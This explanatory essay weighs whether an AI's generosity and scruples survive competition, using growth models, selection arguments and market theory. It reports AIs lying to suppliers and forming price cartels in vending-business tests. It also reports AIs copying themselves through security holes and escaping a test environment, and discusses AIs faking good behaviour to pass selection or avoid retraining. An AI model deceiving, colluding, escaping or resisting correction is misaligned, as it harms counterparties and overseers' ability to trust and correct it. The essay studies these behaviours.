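# Would a benevolent AI's generosity survive competition with less scrupulous AI systems?

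## The question and a simple model of it

A benevolent AI is an AI system that cares about the good of others for its own sake and acts on that care. Philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether such a system could keep its wealth and influence when competing with AI systems that want only to grow, or that will use methods it refuses to use. The worry is that kindness puts a system at a disadvantage, so competitors without it will gain more wealth and influence. The question assumes that someone has already built a benevolent AI, and how to do that is a separate problem.

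Suppose two AI systems each run a vending machine in the same office building. They buy from the same wholesalers, sell to the same few hundred people and pay for their own computing power out of the takings. One reinvests all its profit. The other reinvests nine-tenths and gives the rest to a malaria charity, though nobody asked it to and it expects nothing in return. Will the second business still matter in fifty years? The same question arises, with much higher stakes, if the two systems are competing for data centres or territory.

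The small version is close to things that already happen. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from Andon Labs, a company that puts AI systems in charge of businesses, a system runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In a companion contest, the Arena, several systems run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which came out in December 2026, moved the contest into the real economy, where AI systems think up their own businesses and compete for the most profit. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, three leading systems started five businesses each, with $1,000 and a US bank account per business. All fifteen lost money. The winner, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, lost an average of $89 per business and sold nothing. Seventy-seven hours is a very short time to run a company, so this is weak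 evidence about what AI systems can do in business, but it makes the lobby example less fanciful. None of these contests tests giving, because they score only money and a donated dollar counts as a loss.

Generosity here means spending resources on others without requiring anything in return. Scruples are limits on the means an agent will use, such as a refusal to deceive or threaten. An agent can have either without the other. For example, a swindler who gives the proceeds to an orphanage is generous but has no scruples. A "less scrupulous rival" means a competitor that gives nothing away, uses means the benevolent AI refuses, or both. Selection is the process by which some kinds of agent become more common because they survive longer, grow faster or leave more copies. It is most familiar from biology but does not require genes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*,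 argues that selection among AI systems will favour the selfish ones.

### Two senses of altruism

The words "selfish" and "altruistic" can mislead here because biologists define them by a behaviour's effect on reproduction. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call when it sees a predator warns its group but draws attention to itself. A monkey that keeps quiet benefits from the others' calls and runs less risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines altruism in a way that makes the caller an altruist, because its behaviour lowers its own expected number of offspring and raises that of others, regardless of what, if anything, it intends.

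Evolutionary altruism is behaviour that lowers the agent's own survival or spread and raises another's, whatever the motive. Motivational altruism is behaviour that comes from concern for others, whether or not it leaves the agent worse off in the long run.

A mother who sits up all night with a sick child out of love is a motivational altruist. But her care is no sacrifice in evolutionary terms, because her child passes on her genes. A babysitter who works long hours for strangers purely for pay is still an evolutionary altruist if the work helps the strangers' child grow up and makes the babysitter less likely to have children.

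Selection works against evolutionary altruism, other things being equal, but it does not act directly on motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* notes that any genetically based trait can evolve if it has the right feedback effect on the genes behind it, and applies this to a disposition for psychological altruism. Similarly, if people keep and copy the AI systems that look after them, a system that really cares about people might spread because it cares.

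So whether selection removes a kind AI depends on whether its kindness loses it growth that it never gets back. Biologists face the same problem of deciding over what period to count when they study animals that return favours. A vampire bat that feeds a hungry neighbour tonight and gets a meal from that neighbour next week is worse off only if the observer stops counting after the first night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours counting over the whole lifetime, with the awkward result that most models of "reciprocal altruism" are not about altruism. Generosity as defined above may bring a return but doesn't require one.

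### Three costs

A benevolent AI's most obvious disadvantage is that it gives resources away. Its scruples are a disadvantage too, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives an unusually exact example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda, but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. An honest system might have bargained the price down some other way, but it could not have used the lie that got Opus 5.5 a price 35 cents lower per can.

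An AI system can also be scrupulous about some things and not others. The same Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion with its competitors about thirty times, while its predecessor, Opus 5, proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games.

It is much harder to tell from these results how much scruples reduce earnings overall. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it has the highest average balance of any system playing alone, $15,515. GPT-6 Sol, a far cheaper system from the same company, lied to suppliers and came second with $14,428. So an honest system can come first, but nobody knows whether Astra would have earned more by lying.

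The remaining disadvantage is the extra effort of building an AI with good values, usually called the alignment tax: more training, more testing and perhaps a later launch. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates this tax from the disadvantages that come from the values themselves, such as being unwilling to lie, cheat or steal. Those would remain even if engineers reduced the alignment tax to zero. Only they affect whether an already benevolent AI can keep its place, so this report sets the alignment tax aside from here on.

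### The growth model

A simple model of the lobby example has two AIs that each hold half of all resources, say 100 units, and earn 10% a year on them. The rival reinvests all its earnings, so it grows at 10% a year. The giver donates a tenth of its earnings and reinvests the rest, so it grows at 9%.

After one year the rival has 110 units and the giver 109. The giver's share has slipped from 50% to 49.8%, which nobody would notice. But the gap compounds. After *t* years the giver's share of the total is

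share = 1.09^t / (1.09^t + 1.10^t)

which comes to about 39% after 50 years and about 1% after 500.

Another giver donates half its capital, 50 of its 100 units, on the first day and reinvests all its returns from then on. Its share of the two AIs' combined capital drops at once to a third, or 50 units out of 150. Both AIs then grow at 10%, so the share stays at a third.

| Years elapsed | Share of an AI that donates a tenth of its earnings every year | Share of an AI that gives away half its capital once |
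|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 48% | 33% |
| 50 | 39% | 33% |
| 76 | 33% | 33% |
| 100 | 29% | 33% |
| 200 | 14% | 33% |
| 500 | 1% | 33% |

The steady giver gives away one unit in the first year, while the other gives away fifty, yet from about year 76 onwards the steady giver has the smaller share. Its share shrinks because its growth rate is permanently lower, and the size of that difference affects only how long the decline takes. An AI that donated a hundredth of its earnings instead of a tenth would still fall to a 1% share, but it would take about ten times as long. The decline is quicker when growth is faster. If both AIs earned 100% a year, an AI that donated a tenth of its earnings would be down to a 7% share after 50 years.

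The same equation applies to scruples. An AI that gives nothing away but refuses tactics that would add a percentage point to its yearly return also grows at 9%, while a rival that uses them grows at 10%, so in the model it is equivalent to the donor.

The giver still grows richer, but its share of the total shrinks. After 50 years its 100 units have become roughly 7,400, against 11,700 for the rival. If it only wanted to do a great deal of good in absolute terms, it might carry on giving. Biologists make a similar distinction. Some behaviour leaves an animal with ten extra offspring and each animal it deals with twenty extra, which is an absolute gain but a relative loss, and biologists disagree over whether to call it altruism. An AI that published a cost-saving method worth 10 units to itself and 20 to its rival would likewise become richer but have a smaller share.

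Share matters when the thing in dispute is limited, like the people in the lobby or a data centre that only one bidder can get. It matters most once the total stops growing, because a falling share is then a falling amount. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge describes a worry of this sort, which he takes from Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch". The worry is that AIs can copy themselves so quickly that they may end up in Malthusian competition, where numbers grow until resources are tight for everyone, and values that don't help an agent spread get competed away.

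The model also assumes that the two AIs are equally good at earning, which isolates the effect of giving, but real systems differ widely. A giver that could earn a little over 11% a year would keep pace with its rival even after its donations. In the vending results, GPT-6 Astra would have kept about $14,000 if it had donated a tenth of its profit at the end of the year. That is still well ahead of Opus 5, at $11,182, and slightly behind GPT-6 Sol, which lied to its suppliers. The order of Astra and Sol is uncertain because Andon Labs gives Astra's average with a margin of about $1,070 either way. Greater skill can therefore make up for substantial giving, as long as rivals fail to copy the skill.

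### Four assumptions behind the decline

The slide from a half to a hundredth depends on four assumptions, and the main views about whether generosity would survive dispute different ones.

One assumption is that giving reduces growth, because the giver would otherwise have reinvested every donated unit at 10%. This is a fair description of a young business with more opportunities than cash, but not of one that already has a machine in every lobby in town and nothing useful left to buy. The assumption also fails for an AI that postpones its giving until the competition is over.

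The model also assumes that the giver gets nothing back. No customer prefers its machine because of the malaria charity, no supplier offers it better terms because of its reputation for decency, and none of the people it helps can help it in return. If donations attracted enough customers to raise the giver's return from 10% to about 11.1%, the giver would keep pace with its rival. At any higher return, it would gain on its rival. Its motives could be the same in either case, so the two senses of altruism need to be kept separate.

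The giver's loss also depends on how long the contest lasts. If it ends after ten years, the giver loses about two percentage points of share, which it might reasonably regard as a small loss. Its share shrinks to a remnant only if the contest runs for centuries or growth rates are much higher. Carlsmith declines to define competition, but he says he is particularly interested in the kind where winning adds to the winner's power in later rounds. Compound growth is competition of that kind. It would end if the two AIs reached a point where neither could expand further or take anything from the other, and their shares would then stay fixed.

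Finally, the model assumes that no rule or agreement restrains the rival. The rival can reinvest all its earnings every year, and nobody taxes it, caps its size or makes it keep a promise. A 10% tax on its earnings, spent on anything other than the rival's own growth, would lower its growth rate to 9% and keep the two AIs level.

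## The view that selection removes generosity

In the growth model, the giver's share shrinks, but both AIs survive and neither has descendants. Real AI systems multiply, because a company that likes one runs more copies of it and builds the next version from it, and competitors imitate it. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, expects this process to favour selfish AIs for the same reason that evolution favours lions that kill cubs. A lioness with young cubs is slow to mate again, so male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered. A gene that made a male care for every cub would leave him with fewer of his own, so it would soon become rare. Selection can have this effect without the lions being malicious or knowing anything about genes.

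### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary. Later individuals must resemble earlier ones, which Hendrycks calls retention and biologists call heredity. Some variants must also spread faster than others.

AI systems seem to meet the conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt AIs to different jobs, and an army and an advertising agency want different things. Engineers reuse designs and training data from one version to the next, and one AI can learn by imitating another. Hendrycks gives web browsers as a precedent for copying between rivals. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer and built its successor on the technology behind Google's Chrome. People also use some AI systems much more than others.

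Hendrycks also relies on the Price equation, a formula for how the average level of a trait changes from one round of copying to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the factor by which each individual multiplies, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait multiply faster and negative if they multiply more slowly. The last term averages changes in the trait between an original and its copies, such as those an engineer makes by retraining an AI.

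The two vending-machine AIs are a simple example. The trait is the fraction of earnings that each donates, which is 0.1 for the giver and 0 for its rival, and their resources multiply by 1.09 and 1.10 a year, respectively. The covariance between donation rate and growth is −0.00025, and the average donation rate across all their resources falls from 5% to about 4.98% in the first year, although neither AI has changed its own rate. But the equation only calculates the effect of given growth rates, and it would show generosity rising if givers multiplied faster, so Hendrycks needs separate reasons for thinking that they won't.

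Most of his reasons concern the options open to an AI. An AI ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught. The less restricted AI may obey the law nearly all the time and still gain an advantage on the few occasions when breaking it helps. Similarly, an AI that entangles itself in daily operations will tend to outlast one that doesn't, because people will hesitate to switch off an AI that the whole business depends on. An AI that only seems useful can also spread as well as one that is useful, if its users can't tell the difference. The argument is weaker where other people can see an AI's options and prefer to deal with a more tightly constrained party.

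Hendrycks also points to the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Modern systems learn in ways that their makers only partly understand, and companies adopted them anyway because they work better. This is decent evidence that developers will give up a safety property for performance, but it applies to generosity only if generosity also makes systems perform worse.

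Hendrycks thinks it very unlikely that one careful laboratory, called OpenMind in his hypothetical, will discover how to build human-level AI, make it altruistic and sell it so cheaply that nobody bothers to build another. He expects many AIs from many developers, and if some developers build less altruistic systems, those systems will outcompete the altruistic ones. He draws on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who argued that a population of only altruists is unstable because a selfish newcomer can take what the others offer and give nothing back. Building a benevolent AI therefore doesn't secure its future unless everybody else builds one too or something holds the others back.

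### Why kindness to humans may go unrewarded

Evolution produced humans, who are fairly generous, so selection doesn't always eliminate generosity. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms that biologists usually credit for this and argues that they would do little for humans in a world of very capable AIs.

One way selection can favor generosity is through reciprocity, in which an agent helps those who will help it back or earns a reputation that brings help from others. Reciprocity protects humans only as long as they have something to offer. Hendrycks notes that people cooperate with other people all the time but rarely with ravens.

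Kin selection looks even less promising. It favours helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds what the helper loses. Humans and AIs are not related at all, so no benefit to a human would be large enough. Humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and Hendrycks would not like AIs to treat people as people treat cows. But an AI is fully related to its copies, so kin selection could make AIs nepotistic.

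Groups of cooperators can also beat groups of cheats, but a group of AIs that supported humans who contributed nothing would lose to a group that left the humans out. Kindness within a group also tends not to extend to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy.

Hendrycks also doubts that greater intelligence would make AIs moral. That doubt matters less here because a benevolent AI is already moral, though nothing guarantees that its morals will help it spread.

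These arguments all concern what AIs would do for humans. Hendrycks accepts that AIs may well cooperate with one another, and that difference matters for an AI that is generous to both humans and other AIs. Unlike another AI that supplies the sodas in the lobby, the malaria patients can't return a favour. If Hendrycks is right, selection might leave plenty of decency between AIs while removing generosity to those who have nothing to give in exchange, which is the kind people most want to keep.

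The economist Robin Hanson makes a more general argument, which doesn't require any agent to behave unscrupulously. Some agents put less weight than others on reproduction, which for an AI could mean making copies or building successors. They spend more on other things, whether noble or not, so they leave fewer successors and become a shrinking part of the future.

This argument applies to many agents besides philanthropists. An AI that spent a tenth of its earnings on a marble headquarters would shrink as fast as the one that gives a tenth to charity. The winner in Hanson's argument is a power-maximiser, an agent that wants growth and resources for their own sake, and most selfish people are far from being one. So a generous AI may last a long time among rivals that are merely self-indulgent, but it will start to lose ground when somebody builds a rival that puts everything into growth.

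### Breeders and dogs

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks has not justified his prediction about which traits AIs will evolve. He proves that AIs will undergo natural selection in Lewontin's broad sense, which covers dog breeding, but the traits he predicts come from blind selection, a narrower kind in which nobody is choosing. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as well as lions do, since they vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs leave many more descendants than others. Yet people have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and a dog that attacks people is likely to die young or never breed.

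Their framework comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, including how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Another dimension is whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, which lets a population improve step by step. Wild animals score high on most of these dimensions. Empires are a marginal case because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they reproduce without mutating.

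AI development looks like a marginal case of natural selection in several ways. Rival companies borrow from one another, so their systems don't have separate lines of descent. New versions often differ greatly from their predecessors, whereas evolution usually takes small steps. The most important difference for Boudry and Friederich is that people with some foresight decide what to build, test and release. For example, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

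Breeders can change the sign of the covariance in the Price equation by choosing which AIs to copy. But Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because some breeders want fighting dogs and an army could breed AIs to kill.

Tameness doesn't imply generosity either, which is the main weakness of the comparison with domesticated animals for a benevolent AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich against the fear of power-hungry AI, and describes current systems as selected for usefulness and submissiveness, to the point of flattering users whose beliefs are unhealthy. Such an AI is like a lapdog that serves whoever feeds it. The vending-machine AI that sends a tenth of its profits to a malaria charity is different, and its owner may regard that money as his own. An owner choosing between this machine and one that doesn't donate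 has an obvious reason to copy the second, unless he also cares about malaria.

AI companies also compete with each other. Even if they all wanted kind systems, the companies whose systems earned more would grow faster, so selection would act on the companies themselves. Boudry and Friederich anticipate this objection and answer it with examples from two industries. Air travel became much safer while airlines competed hard, because passengers want safe flights. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became very safe, under strict regulation.

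These examples show that competition can reward good behaviour, but they don't help a giver much. Airline passengers are buying their own safety, whereas people who buy sodas are not the beneficiaries of a malaria charity. Boudry and Friederich also mention analysts who think that excessive safety rules have seriously held back the growth of nuclear power. If those analysts are right, the nuclear example supports the opposite conclusion, because nuclear power, like the giver in the growth model, behaved well and lost ground to competitors that did not carry the same burden.

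Boudry and Friederich concede that if AIs began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, the result could be as dangerous as Hendrycks says. They compare this to domestic animals that escape and breed without human control, which go feral as blind selection takes over again. They add that very intelligent AIs might prevent this from happening to them. Such AIs could plan their own successors, and natural selection might matter less and less.

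That last suggestion confuses two kinds of control. A benevolent AI could ensure that all its successors were as generous as itself, but it could not choose its rivals' successors. If a less generous rival's line grew at 10% and its own at 9%, generous AIs would make up a shrinking share of the population, even if every AI had planned its descendants with perfect foresight.

### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

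In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published "Evolvable AI" in PNAS. In the abstract, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where that control erodes and selection arises by itself. They say cheating, parasitism and deception reliably appear in ecosystem scenarios, even among very simple programs.

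One such case is Tierra, a sealed digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and so did parasites of the parasites. This is good evidence that exploitation can evolve without intelligence or intention, but weaker evidence that generosity would disappear, because the programs were not generous to begin with.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's main objection to the comparison with dogs is that breeding a more intelligent AI may help it escape, whereas breeding a sweeter sugar beet does not help the beet escape. They also warn that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics have selected for resistant bacteria, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

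Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that people have been breeding stronger chess computers for decades without making them any harder to control. He condensed the essay into a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral". The chess example shows that skill need not bring a desire for power. But a chess program can only play chess, so it has no opportunity to escape or acquire anything. This makes it a poor guide to how an AI with access to money would behave.

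They also disagreed about who the breeders are. Anyone can copy and modify an AI whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are freely available. Müller and his co-authors think this resembles an ecology more than a farm, because thousands of users, hobbyists and rival firms all shape what spreads. Some will want AIs that hold people's attention, get past filters or attack other systems. Boudry replied that selection by many people still counts as breeding, since no central office designed medieval crops or the old dog breeds. He added that variety among breeders makes it less likely that one type of AI will take over. In his view, bad actors are people choosing harmful products, much as tobacco companies chose to make cigarettes addictive.

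Boudry has the stronger argument about whether this is blind evolution, but the answer hardly matters for a benevolent AI. If customers keep choosing a more manipulative competitor, the benevolent AI loses market share whether the process is called breeding or ecology. The point about variety is more encouraging. As long as some owners want a generous AI and can afford one, a few generous AIs should survive, just as people still keep dog breeds with no practical use. The influence of these AIs would depend on how rich their owners are.

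*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argued that the breeding of AIs by humans can go wrong even without an ecosystem. Breeders of complex AIs can judge them only by outward behaviour, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry later answered that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but an AI that behaves well only while it is watched is a bigger problem than a dog that does the same. An AI that fakes generosity could collect whatever rewards people offer to kind AIs without giving anything up.

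Müller and colleagues also cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in which they exploited security holes to make unauthorised copies. They say that this is not yet a result of evolution but opens the way to it. That seems right, because selection requires both copying and differences that persist from copy to copy and affect which copies spread.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn this into a checklist. They would ask whether a system can start new copies by itself, and whether its memories, tools or instructions carry over to them. They would also ask whether it can modify itself, whether some versions are favoured over others, and whether it has access to the outside world through web browsers, cloud computers or robots, for example. An AI that runs a business already has this access and faces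 market pressure. It can produce descendants without its owner only if it can also start new businesses run by altered copies of itself.

Boudry expects some AIs to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, but he doesn't expect disaster. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have been in an arms race for decades without either side winning for good, and he thinks obedient AIs would help hunt down the feral ones. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species have emerged from a wider range of relationships than human control. This gives some reason to be wary of a sharp line between obedient and feral AIs. An AI that people pay for and depend on, and that has some influence over its own copying, may not fit neatly into either group.

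### From selfish behaviour to selfish motives

Hendrycks defines "selfish" as a kind of behaviour, which an AI can show without selfish intent. He says an AI often behaves selfishly in this sense when it takes over a task and puts somebody out of work. But in his introduction he moves from the claim that the most influential AIs will be selfish to the claim that they will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". The second claim is about motives and doesn't follow from the first. For example, an AI might put thousands of pharmacists out of work because it wants sick people to have cheap medicine.

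*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, changes the meaning of "selfish" in another way, defining selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, an AI that gave all its money to other AIs could still count as selfish if humans lost influence as a result, though biologists would call it altruistic. Much of what worries people about AI and evolution is the loss of human control, which could happen without anybody being selfish in the everyday sense. The rabies virus, one of the examples in the summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, manipulates its hosts without having any motives. The title of Ramsey and Tao's 2026 paper, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous", seems right, at least on this point.

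In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects to the talk of motives on different grounds. He thinks people confuse two kinds of goals. Evolved animals have drives that persist in every situation and an urge to preserve themselves, whereas an AI has narrow targets that somebody gave it and does nothing unless asked. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in machine learning acts on things like parameters and training procedures, and that no whole system is struggling to survive.

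This describes a chatbot better than the AI agents that companies now leave running on long tasks. One reader replied to Boudry by citing an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident doesn't show that AI evolves, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI waits to be asked. In any case, Boudry's argument can't reassure anyone that a benevolent AI would stay generous under competition, because if AIs have no lasting concerns of their own, then none is benevolent in the full sense and selection has no generosity to remove.

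Boudry and Friederich also discuss an AI that understands how people choose among AIs and hides its selfishness to pass selection. They answer that such an AI must already have been selfish, so this scenario can't explain where selfishness comes from. That is a fair point about origins, but any AI that wants something its breeders would take away has a reason to hide, whether or not it is selfish. A benevolent AI whose owner planned to retrain it to stop donating would have this reason too, and perhaps only its scruples would keep it from pretending.

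Suppose one AI cares about its customers and another only calculates how to keep them. When good service is profitable, the two may act identically, and then the calculating one has no advantage. They act differently when a customer needs help that will never be profitable and that nobody else will hear about, because the caring AI still helps and bears the cost.

How fast this removes caring depends on how often such cases arise and how quickly AIs replace one another. Suppose these cases cost the caring AI a hundredth of its earnings, so that it grows by 9.9% in each round while its rival grows by 10%. Its share would take about 5,000 rounds to fall from a half to a hundredth. If a round is a year, that is about as long as recorded history. Hendrycks would reply that a year is too long, because AIs could pass through many generations in minutes. Even at one round an hour, with the same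 relative advantage each time, 5,000 rounds would take only about seven months. Copying could hardly go that fast if a person had to approve each new version.

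## The view that a patient giver loses nothing

An AI that cares about people does not have to help them right away. If the giver in the growth model wants to do as much good as it can over the long run, donating every year looks like a mistake. It could keep pace with its rival by reinvesting everything, as the rival does, and give later.

In 2013 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that selection does not favour self-interest, because anyone who cares about the future, whatever they want from it, has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The altruist would be foolish to start by making people happy while the other expands unopposed. It will expand too, or join with others to stop its rival, so that it still has resources to use later.

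Christiano argues that selection favours patience. Patient investors end up with more of the wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. Someone who cares what government looks like in a hundred years will spend political influence on that rather than on winning this year's votes. If selection works efficiently, the people who care now about the world in a thousand years will have the most influence over it.

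Many selfish agents would fall behind a patient giver because, like the AI with the marble headquarters, they want to enjoy their wealth now. But a power-maximiser is as patient as anyone, so patience gives the giver no advantage over it. To conclude that the future will be altruistic, Christiano therefore needs a further premise, that most concern for the distant future is concern for others, which he thinks is true. If people set aside their near-term interests, he expects what remains to look much like the moral views they already profess. He admitted that he had formed this impression mostly from academics and intellectuals.

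### The two AIs with giving postponed

After 50 years in the growth model, the steady giver has about 7,400 units and has donated about 815. A patient giver that reinvests everything has about 11,700, the same as its rival, and still holds half the total.

The patient giver can then donate about 4,300 units, more than five times what the steady giver gave, and still have as much capital as the steady giver. If it donates only 815 units, its share falls from 50% to 48%. By this measure, waiting increases both the AI's influence and the amount it gives. The measure leaves out people who needed help in the meantime, since a child who dies of malaria in year three gains nothing from a donation in year 50.

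The arithmetic also works only if the contest ends. If both AIs are still competing in year 50 and the patient giver starts donating a tenth of its earnings, its share declines from then on exactly as the steady giver's did. If the contest never ends, the patient giver must either accept that decline or keep waiting, and if it waits forever, it does no more good than a power-maximiser.

### Why history looks different

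Christiano offers two explanations for why patient altruists have not visibly taken over the world. One is that animals, including humans, rarely choose by working backwards from a distant goal. They follow drives and habits directed at the near future. Evolution could not produce an animal that reproduced because it had calculated that descendants would serve some other purpose, so the animals that spread were those with a direct drive to do what spread them. Christiano sees something similar in organisations. A company that values expansion for its own sake expands readily, while a charity finds it hard to expand as a means to an end without compromising that end.

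His other explanation is that values copy badly from one generation to the next. Parents can't choose their children's values. The founder of a charitable foundation has to hire staff, who slowly pull it back towards the values of the population they come from. The founder's patience therefore does not pass on reliably enough for selection to build on it. A machine might escape both limits if it could plan over centuries and copy its goals exactly.

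Both explanations are plausible. But if they are right, history can neither support nor refute Christiano's view, because agents of the kind he describes have never existed, and any support has to come from theory.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano later stated the idea more precisely in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), where "stealing" a strategy means only copying it. He imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and that an unaligned AI, one whose goals are not what people want, controls the other 1%. The assumption is that for any strategy this AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence that its holders can decide later how to use.

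The assumption supports an argument by Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher. She imagines the humans divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each copying the AI's strategy. Nothing distinguishes the AI from any of the groups, so all 100 parties should expect equal shares, and the humans end up with 99%.

Taylor proves a version of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Her players divide a fixed total under rules that treat everyone alike. A coalition at least *k* times as large as its opponent, where *k* is a whole number, can guarantee itself an expected share of at least *k*/(*k* + 1). With 99 players against one, that is 99%. A coalition with 70% of the players can form two groups as large as the opposing 30%, so it can be sure of only two-thirds. With 60%, it can form only one group as large as the opposing 40%, so it can be sure of only half.

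Minorities have no comparable protection. In one of Taylor's games, everybody names an action, and those who named the most popular one share the whole prize. A majority can agree on a random action, and everyone else has to guess it. A benevolent AI can therefore rely on the theorem only if it and its allies control at least half of the resources.

They must also know what the rival is doing and be able to do the same. Taylor points out that the best way of gaining resources often depends on facts about the agent, such as its location. A vending-machine AI can't take the spot next to the lifts once its rival is there. Christiano thinks that ordinary ways of gathering resources are the easiest to copy, because an AI with good values can make the same investments and send the money to a different bank account. He lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and thinks it is close enough to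 true to reason with, though not strictly true.

### Patience in markets

Economists have studied which traders still have any money after a very long time, though not with altruism in mind. Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that in complete markets this depends only on the traders' patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. A market is complete if traders can buy a claim on every possible event, such as one that pays a dollar if it rains on Tuesday.

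Their survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) gives each trader *i* a survival index, which in the simplest case, where each period's events are independent of the last, is

s_i = log β_i − Σ ρ_s log(ρ_s / ρ_is)

Here β_i is trader *i*'s discount factor, the weight it puts on a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now. A β of 0.99 means that it discounts by about 1% a period. The true probability of event *s* is ρ_s, and trader *i* believes the probability is ρ_is. The sum over all events measures the error in the trader's beliefs and is zero if they are correct. Any trader whose index is lower than another's eventually vanishes, meaning that its consumption tends towards zero.

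Suppose two traders have correct beliefs and equal starting wealth, but one has a β of 0.99 and the other 0.98. In the version of the model that Blume and Easley work through, each trader consumes a fraction 1 − β of its wealth every period, so the patient one consumes 1% and the impatient one 2%. After about 450 periods, the patient trader has 99% of the wealth. But patience can't make up for every mistake. If the patient trader thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, its index drops from about −0.010 to −0.030, below the impatient trader's −0.020, and its share of the wealth shrinks toward zero.

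The index takes no account of what traders consume, so one could spend its 1% on champagne and another on mosquito nets without affecting their survival. Two traders with the same discount factor and the same beliefs stay within fixed proportions of each other for ever, according to Blume and Easley's draft paper *The Market Organism* (2006). This is close to the result Christiano needs, but it also shows that his condition is demanding, because even a patient altruist will disappear if any rival in the market is more patient.

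The theorem assumes that traders live for ever, discount the future at a constant rate and maximise their expected benefit. Each extra unit of consumption is worth less to them than the one before, and they would give up almost anything to avoid consuming nothing. It also assumes that everyone has some income in every period, nobody treats a possible event as impossible, and total resources stay between fixed limits. Traders can gain only by trading, because the model contains no theft, fraud or threats. It therefore bears on whether generosity puts a trader at a disadvantage, but not on whether scruples do.

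The limit on total resources doesn't fit the growth model, in which wealth grows without end. Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if the total grows too fast. In Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), survival depends on a trader's risk aversion as well as its patience and beliefs. Blume and Easley trace this to how quickly extra consumption loses its value to the trader. In a fast-growing economy, traders for whom it loses value slowly are more willing to wait for the richer future, so they do better. That may help altruists, because a donor with twice the money can help roughly twice as many people, whereas extra spending on oneself eventually adds little. Power-maximisers would get the same benefit, because they don't tire of having more either.

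Real markets are incomplete, and in incomplete markets the result can fail. Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) describes an example in which over-optimistic traders push asset prices so high that better-informed traders sensibly choose to consume more now and save less, and as a result the better-informed traders vanish from the market.

Accurate beliefs are also hard to come by. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compared two kinds of learning algorithm that could run an investment fund. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the market and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. A no-regret learner assumes nothing about the market and tries to do nearly as well as the best fixed investment rule would have done in hindsight. The Bayesian drives the no-regret learner out if its hypotheses include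 the truth, but is almost certain to be driven out itself if they miss the truth even slightly. A patient, generous AI could therefore lose everything through a tiny error in its view of the market. Its rival could lose everything the same way, and such errors have no obvious connection with kindness.

### Happy worlds and locusts

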